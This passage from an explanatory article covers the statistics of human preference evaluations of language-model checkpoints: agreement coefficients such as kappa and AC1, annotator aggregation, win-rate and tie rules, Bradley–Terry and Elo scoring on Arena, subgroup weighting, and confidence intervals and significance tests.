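where p is the share of all judgments that favour the later stage. Here p_e is 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.196, and AC1 is about 0.78.

For Gwet, chance means guessing. Two annotators agree by chance when at least one of them guesses and their answers happen to match, which a guess between two options will do half the time. Nobody can observe how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they spread their judgments. His estimate is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 when the judgments split evenly and approaches 0 as one stage wins everything. In the example, it implies that somebody guessed on about 39 of the 100 pairs, and that about 20 of those matched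 by luck. With K options, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, the chance term becomes

$$p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where π_k is the share of judgments that went to option k. It can never exceed 0.5, even if some annotators answer completely at random.

Researchers often describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch, on which 0.08 is "slight" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so the labels are also unsuitable for AC1.

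### Why a clear winner pushes kappa down

Gwet explains the problem with a simple model. One response in each pair really is better, and each annotator identifies it with the same probability whichever stage wrote it. If two annotators are each right 90 percent of the time, independently, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent, of pairs. That figure stays the same however often the later stage is better, but kappa does not:

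| Pairs in which the later stage is really better | Later stage's win rate | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 74% | 82% | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 86% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 89% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

When one stage wins nearly every comparison, two unrelated sets of choices would also match most of the time, so the chance term rises almost to the observed agreement. Because the last row is close to the 100-pair example, that example could have come from two careful annotators and a later stage that was nearly always better.

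The effect can produce a negative value. In an example from Gwet, two people classify 125 cases and agree on 94.4 percent of them, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

Kappa also becomes fragile, because it depends on the few pairs that the losing stage might have won. Suppose the annotators in the 100-pair example had agreed on the earlier stage in six pairs instead of two, and split on 14 instead of 18. Raw agreement would rise from 82 to 86 percent and AC1 from 0.78 to 0.82, but kappa would jump from 0.08 to 0.38.

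### Should AC1 replace kappa?

The case for AC1 is that a measure of annotator agreement shouldn't fall sharply just because the developer trained a better model. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) compared the two coefficients on clinicians' diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients. The group, which included Gwet, favoured AC1 because it was more stable and depended less on how common a disorder was.

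But a coefficient can also be stable because it stays high even when the annotators' choices are unrelated. Suppose two annotators each pick the later stage in 89 percent of pairs, independently of each other. They will still agree on about 80 percent of pairs, and AC1 will be about 0.76, almost the same as in the worked example, while kappa will be 0.

The low kappa in the example reflects how little the annotators agreed on which pairs favored the earlier stage. Each preferred the earlier stage in 11 pairs, but they shared only two of those pairs, and would have shared about one by chance. A developer looking for prompts on which training made the model worse would therefore learn very little from these two people, though this hardly matters if the developer only wants to know which stage most people prefer.

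Gwet's model also fits diagnoses better than preferences. It assumes that anyone who isn't guessing is right, so two people who are certain can never disagree. But two annotators with different tastes can be certain of opposite preferences without either being mistaken.

It is best to publish the table of counts, so that readers can calculate any coefficient. Readers who have only raw agreement and AC1 can often still estimate other coefficients. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.2 percent agreement and an AC1 of 0.70 for human checks of 200 test cases for a benchmark of personalised AI agents. If the annotators gave yes/no answers, those figures imply a kappa of about 0.4.

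The developer should also report how the software coded the judgments, because two studies that code them differently can report very different kappas for equally consistent annotators. The worked example coded each choice as "later stage" or "earlier stage". If the software had instead randomised the order of the responses and recorded "left" or "right", the choices would have split about evenly between the two sides, and kappa for the same 100 pairs would have been about 0.64. Chance would then mean picking a side at random, so a shared preference for the later stage would count as real agreement. When choices are coded by stage, the formula subtracts most of that agreement as chance.

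### More annotators and graded scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same option on an item, averaged over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of π_k², where π_k is option k's share of all annotators' pooled judgments. Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own shares. Fleiss' kappa needs only the number of votes for each option on each item, so different people can judge different items, as they usually do on a crowdsourcing platform. Both give 0.08 in the worked example because the two annotators picked the later stage equally often.

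Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected between two judgments drawn at random from all the judgments. For the 100 pairs, alpha is about 0.09. Alpha can be calculated even when some judgments are missing, and on a graded scale it can give more weight to a four-point difference than to a one-point difference.

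AC2 is a version of AC1 for graded scales that gives partial credit when two annotators' ratings are close. If the credit falls evenly with distance on a seven-point scale, the credit for ratings of 5 and 6 is 5/6 of full credit, and ratings of 1 and 7 get none. If it falls with the square of the distance, the credit for 5 and 6 is 35/36. The choice of weighting can change the coefficient considerably, so the developer has to report which one they used.

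Correlation measures how consistently two annotators' scores rise and fall together, not whether they agree. If one annotator always scores one point lower than the other, their scores will correlate perfectly but never match.

### Agreement depends on the models being compared

Touvron and colleagues used AC2 to measure agreement in the human evaluation of Llama 2, where three annotators rated each comparison on a seven-point helpfulness scale. The coefficient ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was near the low end when the two models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT, and near the high end when one model clearly won, as with the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Falcon 40B.

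We should expect this pattern even if the annotators are equally careful every time. If each annotator has a 90 percent chance of preferring the later stage's response to any prompt, two of them will agree 82 percent of the time. At 70 percent, they will agree 58 percent of the time, and at 55 percent, just over half the time. Successive checkpoints often become more alike as training goes on, which leaves annotators less to agree about. A fall in agreement from one round to the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators have become careless. To check, the developer can have the annotators in each round judge the same small set of old pairs, on which agreement should stay about the same if they are equally careful.

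However, part of the pattern may come from the coefficient. AC1 rises as the winner becomes clearer even when raw agreement stays at 82 percent, and AC2 can do the same. A close win rate also doesn't prove that the responses are alike. If one model is much better at writing and the other at factual questions, each can win half the prompts by a wide margin, and annotators will often agree.

Llama 2's safety figures require similar care. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, with the two lowest ratings counting as safety violations. AC2 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 and averaged 0.92 for the Llama 2 models. Touvron and colleagues interpret this as high agreement, and note that it was lower for models with many violations, such as Vicuna. But violations were rare in Llama 2's responses, at about 4 percent for one of the models. If two annotators each flagged 4 percent of responses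 at random, AC1 for their yes/no answers would also be about 0.92. We therefore can't tell from the coefficient whether the annotators agreed about which responses were unsafe, though they may well have.

### Low agreement does not make a result worthless

A win rate can be informative even if the annotators hardly agree with each other. Suppose two annotators judge each of 1,000 pairs, and every annotator has an independent 60 percent chance of preferring the later stage. They agree on 52 percent of pairs, barely more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses, and kappa is 0. The 2,000 independent judgments still give a win rate of about 60 percent, with a margin of error of about two points. The developer can be confident that people prefer the later stage more often than not, but can't tell which individual prompts it improved.

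Low agreement is a reason to investigate why annotators disagree. If 60 percent of annotators always preferred the later stage and 40 percent always preferred the earlier one, two annotators drawn at random would agree 52 percent of the time, and the win rate would depend on whom the developer had recruited. If some annotators clicked at random, the true preference is stronger than it looks.

### High agreement does not make it valid

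Annotators who share a bias will agree with each other. Suppose they pick the more confident response 95 percent of the time, whether or not it is correct, and the later stage sounds more confident in 90 out of 100 pairs. Two annotators will agree on about 90 percent of pairs, with a kappa of about 0.61 and an AC1 of about 0.87, and the later stage will win 86 percent of comparisons.

Now suppose that the earlier stage gave the more accurate answer in 60 of those pairs. None of the figures changes, because the calculation doesn't use accuracy. Annotators can share a blind spot, as those without clinical training did in the study of emotional support when they overlooked the same endorsements. The developer can detect a shared blind spot only by comparing the annotators' judgments with something outside the panel, such as an expert's verdict or a checked answer.

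### What five annotators per item can show

UPHELD, the dataset of chat replies that Subasic and colleagues published in 2026, has five judgments for every item. Annotators saw a conversation, a professional writer's next turn, and a model's version of it. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's reply was reasonable. These are comparisons with a human reference, so the results don't show how much people agree about which of two models they prefer.

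The average Cohen's kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on about a quarter of the items. Full agreement becomes less likely with more annotators, so the second figure makes agreement look worse than it is. If each annotator independently had a 76 percent chance of giving the most common answer, all five would give it only a quarter of the time, while three annotators would all give it 44 percent of the time. Rates of full agreement are therefore comparable only between studies with the same number of annotators per item. Kappa may also understate agreement on whether replies were reasonable, because annotators judged most of them reasonable.

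Subasic and colleagues tested model judges on items with different levels of human agreement. When all five people gave the same score, a model judge using a five-point scale matched it 63 percent of the time. It matched the most common score 38 percent of the time when three or four people agreed, and 34 percent when two did. The match rate for a yes/no judge fell from 93 percent to about 76 percent.

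The researchers conclude that human disagreement indicates how difficult an item is. That is reasonable, but when only two of five annotators chose the "winning" score, a model judge that gives a different score may agree with one of the other three. Individual annotators matched the winning score on such items only 47 percent of the time. Some of the unanimous items were probably very easy, since annotators agreed most about the random replies and paraphrases that the researchers included as checks.

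Before replacing annotators with a model judge, developers often test it on items with clear human agreement. In UPHELD, the yes/no judge's correlation with human ratings of content was 0.33 across all items and 0.83 on those where all annotators agreed. Successive training stages tend to produce the close pairs on which people disagree, so testing the judge only on unanimous items would make it look far more reliable than it would be in use.

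## Turning judgments into one score

Turning judgments into a result takes up to three steps. The developer combines several annotators' judgments of one pair of responses into a verdict, combines the verdicts on many prompts into a win rate for two checkpoints, and converts the results for many pairs of checkpoints into scores on one scale. The method chosen at any step can determine which checkpoint wins.

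### From several annotators to one verdict

Suppose three annotators compare stages A and B on five prompts. On three prompts, two annotators prefer B and one prefers A. On the other two, all three prefer A. Pooling, which counts every judgment equally, gives A a 9–6 win. A majority vote on each prompt gives B a 3–2 win.

Both counts are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled figure estimates how likely a random person is to prefer A's response on a random prompt, here 60 percent. The majority vote estimates the share of prompts on which most people prefer B's response, also 60 percent. Pooling suits a developer who wants to know which checkpoint users will prefer more often. Majority votes make more sense when everyone has to get the same response, as with fixed answers on a help page.

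Majority votes also exaggerate a small lead, and more so with larger panels. If every annotator has an independent 60 percent chance of preferring B on any prompt, the pooled win rate will be about 60 percent however many people judge. But B will win about 65 percent of majority votes with three annotators per prompt, 68 percent with five, and 85 percent with 25. Majority-vote win rates from studies with different panel sizes are therefore not comparable. Pooling has a smaller problem, which is that prompts with more judgments count for more. If some prompts have ten judgments and others three, the developer should average within each prompt first.

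Both methods treat all annotators as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates each annotator's reliability from the judgments themselves. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person chooses each answer for each possible true answer. The true answers are unknown, so the calculation starts with a guess, such as the majority vote. It estimates the annotators' tables from that guess, uses the tables to make a better guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. If an annotator who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with two who are each right 60 percent of the time, the model can still favour her answer. Her judgment gives odds of 9 to 1 for her answer, and theirs give combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, for the other. Dividing 9 by 2.25 gives odds of 4 to 1 that she is right, a probability of 80 percent.

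A simpler model, GLAD, gives each annotator one ability score and each item a difficulty score. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that GLAD assumes annotators' errors are symmetric. It would miss an annotator who usually recognises the better response when it is on the left but often overlooks it on the right. Dawid and Skene's model can capture this pattern if the developer records choices as left or right.

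In a simulation with three to seven votes per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. The lead shrank to about three points when no annotators were adversarial. The simulation gave each item a true label and each annotator a fixed accuracy, conditions that suit Dawid–Skene well. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) favors majority vote, citing earlier studies in which it beat models like Dawid–Skene when 10 to 20 fairly good annotators judged each item, because the models had fitted noise.

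*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested how confident these methods should be, using 39 human-annotated datasets. Majority vote was generally underconfident when vote share was read as confidence (67 percent for a 2–1 vote), meaning the winning label was right more often than its vote share. Dawid–Skene was overconfident. One likely reason is that it assumes annotators make mistakes independently, so it treats a mistake that several of them share as strong evidence.

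These datasets had reference labels for tasks such as naming what is in an image. Preferences usually have no such label, which is the main objection to using annotator models for them. If 60 percent of annotators like long answers and 40 percent like short ones, the model may treat the second group as unreliable and give its judgments less weight. Annotator models are better suited to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a response contains a made-up fact.

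### Three win rates from the same counts

If checkpoint B wins W comparisons, loses L and ties T, a developer can calculate its win rate in three ways:

- wins over all judgments, W / (W + L + T)
- wins over decisive judgments, W / (W + L)
- wins plus half the ties, (W + T/2) / (W + L + T)

Here are three imaginary checkpoints, P, Q and R, after 100 comparisons each with the same baseline:

| Checkpoint | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins over all | Wins over decisive | Wins plus half the ties |
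|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 38 | 2 | **60%** | 61% | 61% |
| Q | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 75% | **65%** |
| R | 30 | 5 | 65 | 30% | **86%** | 62.5% |

Each rule puts a different checkpoint first. P produces the most responses that annotators prefer to the baseline's, but also the most that they like less. R rarely makes a response worse, and usually makes no difference annotators can see. The third rule depends only on the gap between wins and losses, which is largest for Q. A developer who mainly wants to avoid regressions might reasonably choose R, even though it ranks last under the first rule.

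When annotators compare two checkpoints directly, the three rules always agree on which is ahead, but their percentages can differ widely. Weng and colleagues reported 50.7 percent wins and 8.7 percent losses, which gives a win rate of 51 percent over all judgments, 85 percent over decisive ones, and 71 percent if each tie counts as half a win. A reader who saw only the first figure could mistake a clear lead for an even split, so the developer should publish the counts of wins, losses, and ties.

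The rule for ties matters especially when comparing training stages, because related models tie often. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Voters declared a tie in 44 percent of comparisons between versions of the same model and 35 percent of comparisons between unrelated models.

A tie doesn't always mean that two models are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws reflect the difficulty and subjectivity of the query more than the equality of the models. Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved their predictions of results by 1 to 3 percent. A "both bad" verdict is even less like a draw between equals, but early Arena code, quoted by a user in the online discussion *Human level representation?*, treated it the same as a tie and gave each model half a win.

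### Many pairs on one scale

A developer comparing several checkpoints may want one score for each. The Bradley–Terry model provides this by assuming that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer B to A 60 percent of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. If they also prefer C to B 60 percent of the time, the odds that they prefer C to A are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a probability of 2.25 / 3.25, or about 69 percent.

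The formula follows from that assumption. Pick any model as a reference, and let w be another model's odds of beating it. To compare model i with model j, go through the reference: the odds of i beating the reference are wᵢ, and the odds of the reference beating j are 1/wⱼ. Multiplying them gives odds of wᵢ/wⱼ that i beats j. With scores defined as s = ln w, the probability is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

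This is the same function that turns a reward model's scores into a predicted preference. A gap of about 0.41 between two scores means a 60 percent chance of winning, and twice that gap means 69 percent.

To fit the model, software searches for the scores that make the observed results most probable. *VisionArena* (2024), a ranking of models that handle images, treats this as a logistic regression. Each comparison has a value of 1 for the model shown first, −1 for the model shown second and 0 for every other model, and the outcome is 1 if the first model won. Only differences between scores matter, so the developer sets one model's score to a fixed value. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the comparisons must also connect all the models, directly or through others. If annotators compare SFT checkpoints only with each other and RLHF checkpoints only with each other, the developer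 can't place the two groups on one scale.

The odds in real results rarely multiply exactly. Suppose annotators judge 100 pairs of responses for each pairing of checkpoints A, B and C, and the later model wins 60 every time, including C against A. The best-fitting scores then imply that B beats A and C beats B 57 percent of the time, and that C beats A 63 percent of the time, instead of the observed 60 percent in each case. With only two checkpoints, the scores can match the results exactly, but they add no information because the gap between them is just the win rate over decisive judgments in another form.

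A surprising result also moves the scores more than an expected one. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers swapped the top two models by removing two of 57,477 Arena votes. In both votes, the leading model had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The top two were both versions of GPT-4, and comparisons of training stages also often involve closely matched, related models.

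### Elo and models that include ties

Elo, the rating system from chess, uses the same curve with different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a lead of 70 points means a win rate of about 60 percent, and 141 points means about 69 percent. Elo finds the ratings differently, by adding K × (result − expected result) to a player's rating after every game. A win counts as 1, and the organiser chooses K. With K set to 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points, and one that had a 69 percent chance of winning gains about 10.

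Because Elo ratings change one game at a time, their final values depend on the order of the games, and recent games count more. This is useful for chess players, whose skill changes, but a saved checkpoint stays the same. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that if models have fixed true scores, Elo ratings never settle on them, while a Bradley–Terry fit to all the data does. In a study described by the University of Michigan (2025), Elo rankings also depended heavily on users' settings, and Bradley–Terry has no such settings. Arena started with Elo and later switched to Bradley–Terry. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Methodology* describes the system behind another public ranking, SEAL Showdown, as Elo-based.

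Neither system predicts ties. The simplest remedy is to enter each tie as half a win for both sides. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes how Arena's fit does this, by giving a win or loss a weight of 2 and a tie a weight of 1 in each direction. The alternative is to model ties directly. In Davidson's version, with d for the gap between the two scores, the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie are in the proportions

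$$e^{d/2} \;:\; e^{-d/2} \;:\; \nu$$

where ν is larger when annotators declare more ties. With ν = 1, equal models win, lose and tie a third of the time each. If the gap is 0.41, the better model wins 40 percent, loses 27 percent and ties 33 percent, so it still wins 60 percent of decisive judgments.

Rao and Kupper's model instead assumes that annotators name a winner only if they perceive a difference larger than a threshold η. The chance that i wins becomes 1 / (1 + e^(η − d)), the chance that j wins becomes 1 / (1 + e^(η + d)), and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If equal language models again tie a third of the time, a gap of 0.41 gives the better one 63 percent of decisive judgments. A score gap therefore means something slightly different in each statistical model, so gaps are not directly comparable across them.

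### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees two responses without model names, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count. Arena chooses the pairs of models mostly at random, though its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires every pair to include at least one publicly available model. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before Arena lists it.

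LMArena discards some votes before it calculates the scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it strengthened its filters in July 2025, and the limit on very common prompts removed about 10 percent of votes. It also dropped conversations in which people tried to find out which model they were using, and in September 2025 it added a filter for voters with statistically unusual patterns.

Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining votes, giving more weight to pairs of models that have been compared less often, so that popular models don't dominate. The weights correct for which models Arena shows, but not for who visits or what visitors ask. Finally, Arena rescales the scores to look like chess ratings. Beside each score it publishes a range of possible ranks, based on confidence intervals.

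The basic fit can also include terms for known biases. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10 percent of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term for each bias, so that a model gets less credit for a win that its position or the conversation's history helps explain. A similar term adjusts for response style. A developer who can't balance the order of responses could also add a position term.

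The new votes also changed what the scores measure. The conversations they come from contain longer, harder requests and more coding, and every vote is decisive because Arena leaves out skipped battles. A model's score could therefore change even if voters' opinion of it on the older kinds of prompt stayed the same.

### Near-copies and cycles

Giving each model a single score fixes the predicted win rate for every pair of models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues' Arena study shows that these predictions understate the gap between closely related models. With ties excluded, the observed log-odds of a win between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as predicted. At that ratio, a predicted win rate of 55 percent corresponds to an observed rate of 57 percent, and a predicted 70 percent to an observed 76 percent. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of 7,797 decisive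 votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

Psychologists have long explained this by pointing out that two nearly identical responses share most of their qualities, so people judge them on the few that differ, and one response is usually better on those. When two responses differ in many ways, personal taste has more influence and preferences split more evenly.

The size of the version effect is uncertain. It falls to 1.19 if ties count as half wins. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, it was 1.23, with an interval consistent with no effect. Bakshi and colleagues also found that correcting for it hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Still, a developer who compares two stages by their public scores may underestimate the difference between them.

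The effect could also help explain why Bradley–Terry overstated InstructGPT's win rate over the FLAN model. The prediction relied on comparisons with an SFT baseline closely related to InstructGPT. If people judged between those two models unusually decisively, InstructGPT's lead over the baseline would have been a poor predictor of its lead over a less similar model.

A deeper objection is that preferences can form a cycle. For example, a third of annotators might rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. Each person is consistent, but no set of scores can reproduce these results. Bradley–Terry would give all three models the same score and predict an even split for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles can also arise when people judge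 different pairs on different attributes, such as accuracy in one and tone in another.

Some models, such as the General Preference Model discussed in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), allow cycles by giving each option several numbers instead of one. But on the Arena votes, Bakshi and colleagues found that such models predicted new results almost no better than plain Bradley–Terry. Cycles therefore seem to be a minor problem for average preferences on Arena.

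### Minorities in an average

Groups with different preferences cause a more serious problem, even when comparing only two checkpoints. If 60 percent of users slightly prefer stage B's blunt tone and 40 percent can't stand it, B wins, because the votes record which response each person prefers but not how strongly.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof of this limitation for Bradley–Terry scores when preferences depend on something the data leave out, such as who is judging. If the pairs are drawn uniformly, the scores rank options by their average chance of winning, known as the Borda count, rather than by how much people benefit on average. When the pairs were not drawn uniformly, the scores failed to match even the Borda order in 107 of the 153 conditions the paper tested.

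A ranking can leave a large group without a model they like near the top. In an example from *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), users try a leaderboard's top three models to find one they like, but 40 percent of them dislike all three. Moving a model this group likes into the top three would give them a usable choice. The paper uses social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences, to design leaderboards that represent such groups.

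Language is one of the main factors that divide voters on Arena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that voters agreed much more within language groups than overall, and that even the top models' ranks varied substantially between language families. A global ranking can therefore reflect mainly the preferences of the largest group.

### Scores by group and by type of prompt

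The most direct response is to calculate separate scores. Arena publishes rankings for eight occupational fields, such as medicine and law, and for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5 percent of all prompts. Petrova and colleagues ranked models separately by age group, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the older groups in both the UK and the US.

Splitting the votes by group makes each score less certain. When Khalaf and colleagues analysed data from HUMAINE, Petrova's team's leaderboard, they kept only 15 of its 33 models so that each group would have enough comparisons linking the models. Even so, one ethnic group had 14,266 votes and another had only 1,392, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models. A developer with two checkpoints has only one pair to test, so the same number of votes would give a useful score for every group.

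The developer has to record annotators' groups while collecting the judgments. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal hidden types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Asking people about their language, age or preferred answer length is easier than trying to infer these details later.

Separate scores also let a developer correct the overall score. Suppose stage B wins 70 percent of comparisons among English speakers and 40 percent among everyone else. If English speakers cast 90 percent of the votes, the pooled win rate is 67 percent. If they are half of the developer's users, weighting the two groups equally gives 55 percent.

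Any such weighting involves a value judgment. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. The paper concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF but argues that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral. Weighting by number of users favours the majority. A developer could instead require in advance that a new stage win at least half of its comparisons in every large group. Stage B would then fail despite its overall lead, because most people outside the English-speaking group prefer the old checkpoint.

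## How many judgments are needed, and what counts as a real difference

Suppose three annotators compare the responses of an earlier and a later training stage to each of 150 prompts, with no ties allowed, and choose the later stage in 55 percent of the 450 judgments. If the judgments were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 50.4 to 59.6 percent. (If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true win rate.) This interval is too narrow, because three judgments of the same pair of responses are not independent, so although it excludes an even split, which would suggest that the later stage is better, a correct interval might not.

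### Why three judgments count for less than three

If the later stage's response answers the wrong question, all three annotators will probably reject it, so the second and third judgments add little to the first. Statisticians measure this redundancy with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 1 when annotators always make the same choice on a prompt and 0 when one annotator's choice doesn't help predict another's. For forced choices coded by stage, ρ nearly equals Fleiss' kappa.

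With m judgments per prompt, the overlap multiplies the variance of the win rate by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The factor comes from adding up m correlated judgments, each of which contributes its own variance plus a fraction ρ of that variance for each of the m − 1 others. With three annotators and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.3, or 1.6, so the 450 judgments carry as much information as 450 / 1.6, or about 280, independent ones. The corrected interval runs from 49.2 to 60.8 percent, which includes an even split.

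The more reliably annotators agree about individual prompts, the less a developer gains by asking a second or third person about the same prompt.

Judgments by the same annotator also overlap. Suppose ten people supply the 450 judgments, 45 each, and differences in their general liking for the later stage account for 5 percent of the variance. The factor for annotators alone is then 1 + 44 × 0.05, or 3.2. With both kinds of overlap, the 450 judgments carry about as much information as 118 independent ones. Ten such annotators can never supply more than the equivalent of 200 independent judgments, however many prompts they read. This limit applies if the developer wants to know what people in general prefer, not just what these ten prefer.

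Researchers often overlook such overlaps in automatic evaluations too. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another study that found typical standard errors to be 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is 50 percent too small, a reported margin of error of four points should be eight.

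### More prompts or more annotators

For a fixed number of judgments, spreading them over more prompts gives a more precise win rate. With ρ = 0.3, and leaving aside the overlap within annotators, 450 judgments are worth the following:

| Prompts | Judgments per prompt | Equivalent independent judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 1 | 450 |
| 150 | 3 | 281 |
| 90 | 5 | 205 |
| 45 | 10 | 122 |

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in real annotation data, at all 15 budgets tested and significantly at 14. In the three datasets used to test extra labels, the first additional label for an item improved predictions about two and a half to three times as much as the second. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule, and its task was forecasting annotators' labels, not choosing between checkpoints.

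Other researchers recommend more annotators. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compared analyses that tracked each person's behaviour across items with analyses that didn't. On one dataset, tracking raised both the best number of annotators, from 40 to 100, and the budget needed for a significant result.

The two recommendations are compatible because a developer can hire many people without giving each prompt to many people. In the example above, 450 prompts with one judgment each are equivalent to about 141 independent judgments if ten annotators share the work, and about 375 if 90 do. The developer should still have several people judge some of the prompts, since with only one judgment per prompt it can't estimate ρ or learn why people disagree.

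### Testing the difference

The sign test is the simplest test that accounts for the overlap within prompts. The developer reduces each prompt to one outcome, such as the majority verdict, discards the ties, and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. Suppose the later stage wins 70 prompts, the earlier stage wins 50, and 30 have no winner. A fair coin tossed 120 times would give a 70–50 split or a more uneven one about 8 percent of the time. This probability, called the p-value, is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the difference is not significant.

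The sign test ignores the size of each majority, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. It also tests whether the later stage wins most prompts, not whether it wins most judgments, and the two results can differ, as the previous section explained.

The developer can get an interval for the pooled win rate by resampling whole prompts. A program draws 150 prompts at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and keeps all three judgments for each one drawn. It calculates the win rate, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Drawing individual judgments instead would ignore their grouping by prompt and make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent tests.

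Neither method allows for annotators who each judge many prompts. A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of overlap at once:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta + u_i + v_j$$

Here P is the probability that annotator j prefers the later stage on prompt i. u is how much more prompt i favours the later stage than a typical prompt does, and v is the same for annotator j. If β is above zero, a typical annotator prefers the later stage on a typical prompt. The software treats u and v as random draws from populations of prompts and people, estimates how much each varies, and tests whether β is zero. The model needs a reasonable number of annotators, because four are too few to estimate how much people vary.

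The even share against which a model's win rate is judged depends on how many models are compared. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026), people chose among responses from four models: an SFT baseline and versions of it trained with DPO, ORPO, and the paper's own method, COALA. COALA won 39.1 percent of 107 choices, with an interval of 29.9 to 48.3, which is clearly above the even share of 25 percent. Showing that COALA beat the runner-up would require a test of the difference between the two, because one rival could have won more than half of the remaining 61 percent.

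### One-sided tests, and results that find nothing

A one-sided test counts only differences in the direction the developer predicted. For the 70–50 split, it halves the p-value to about 4 percent, making a non-significant result significant. This makes it tempting to switch to a one-sided test after seeing the data.

A one-sided test is defensible if the developer chose the direction beforehand and would treat a loss exactly like a draw. This holds for a team that will release the new checkpoint only if people prefer it and will otherwise keep the old one, but not for a team that wants to know how DPO changed its model, because evidence of harm would matter. *SFT-TA* (2025) used one-sided tests to check whether a system outperformed a human baseline, but also required a win rate above 70 percent before claiming a reliable gain. At the same 5 percent threshold, a one-sided test accepts weaker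 evidence than a two-sided one, so readers need to know which the developer used.

A non-significant result does not show that two stages are equal. The results of *AD4EDU*, for example, were compatible with both an even split between DPO and SFT and a large advantage for SFT. To claim that a stage made no important difference, the developer should decide in advance what difference would matter, say a win rate outside 47 to 53 percent, and show that the whole confidence interval lies inside those limits. When the win rate is near 50 percent, narrowing the interval to two points on either side takes about 2,400 independent judgments.

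In a very large sample, a difference can be statistically significant even if few users would notice it. With 20,000 independent judgments, for example, a win rate of 51 percent is clearly significant.

### How many prompts to judge

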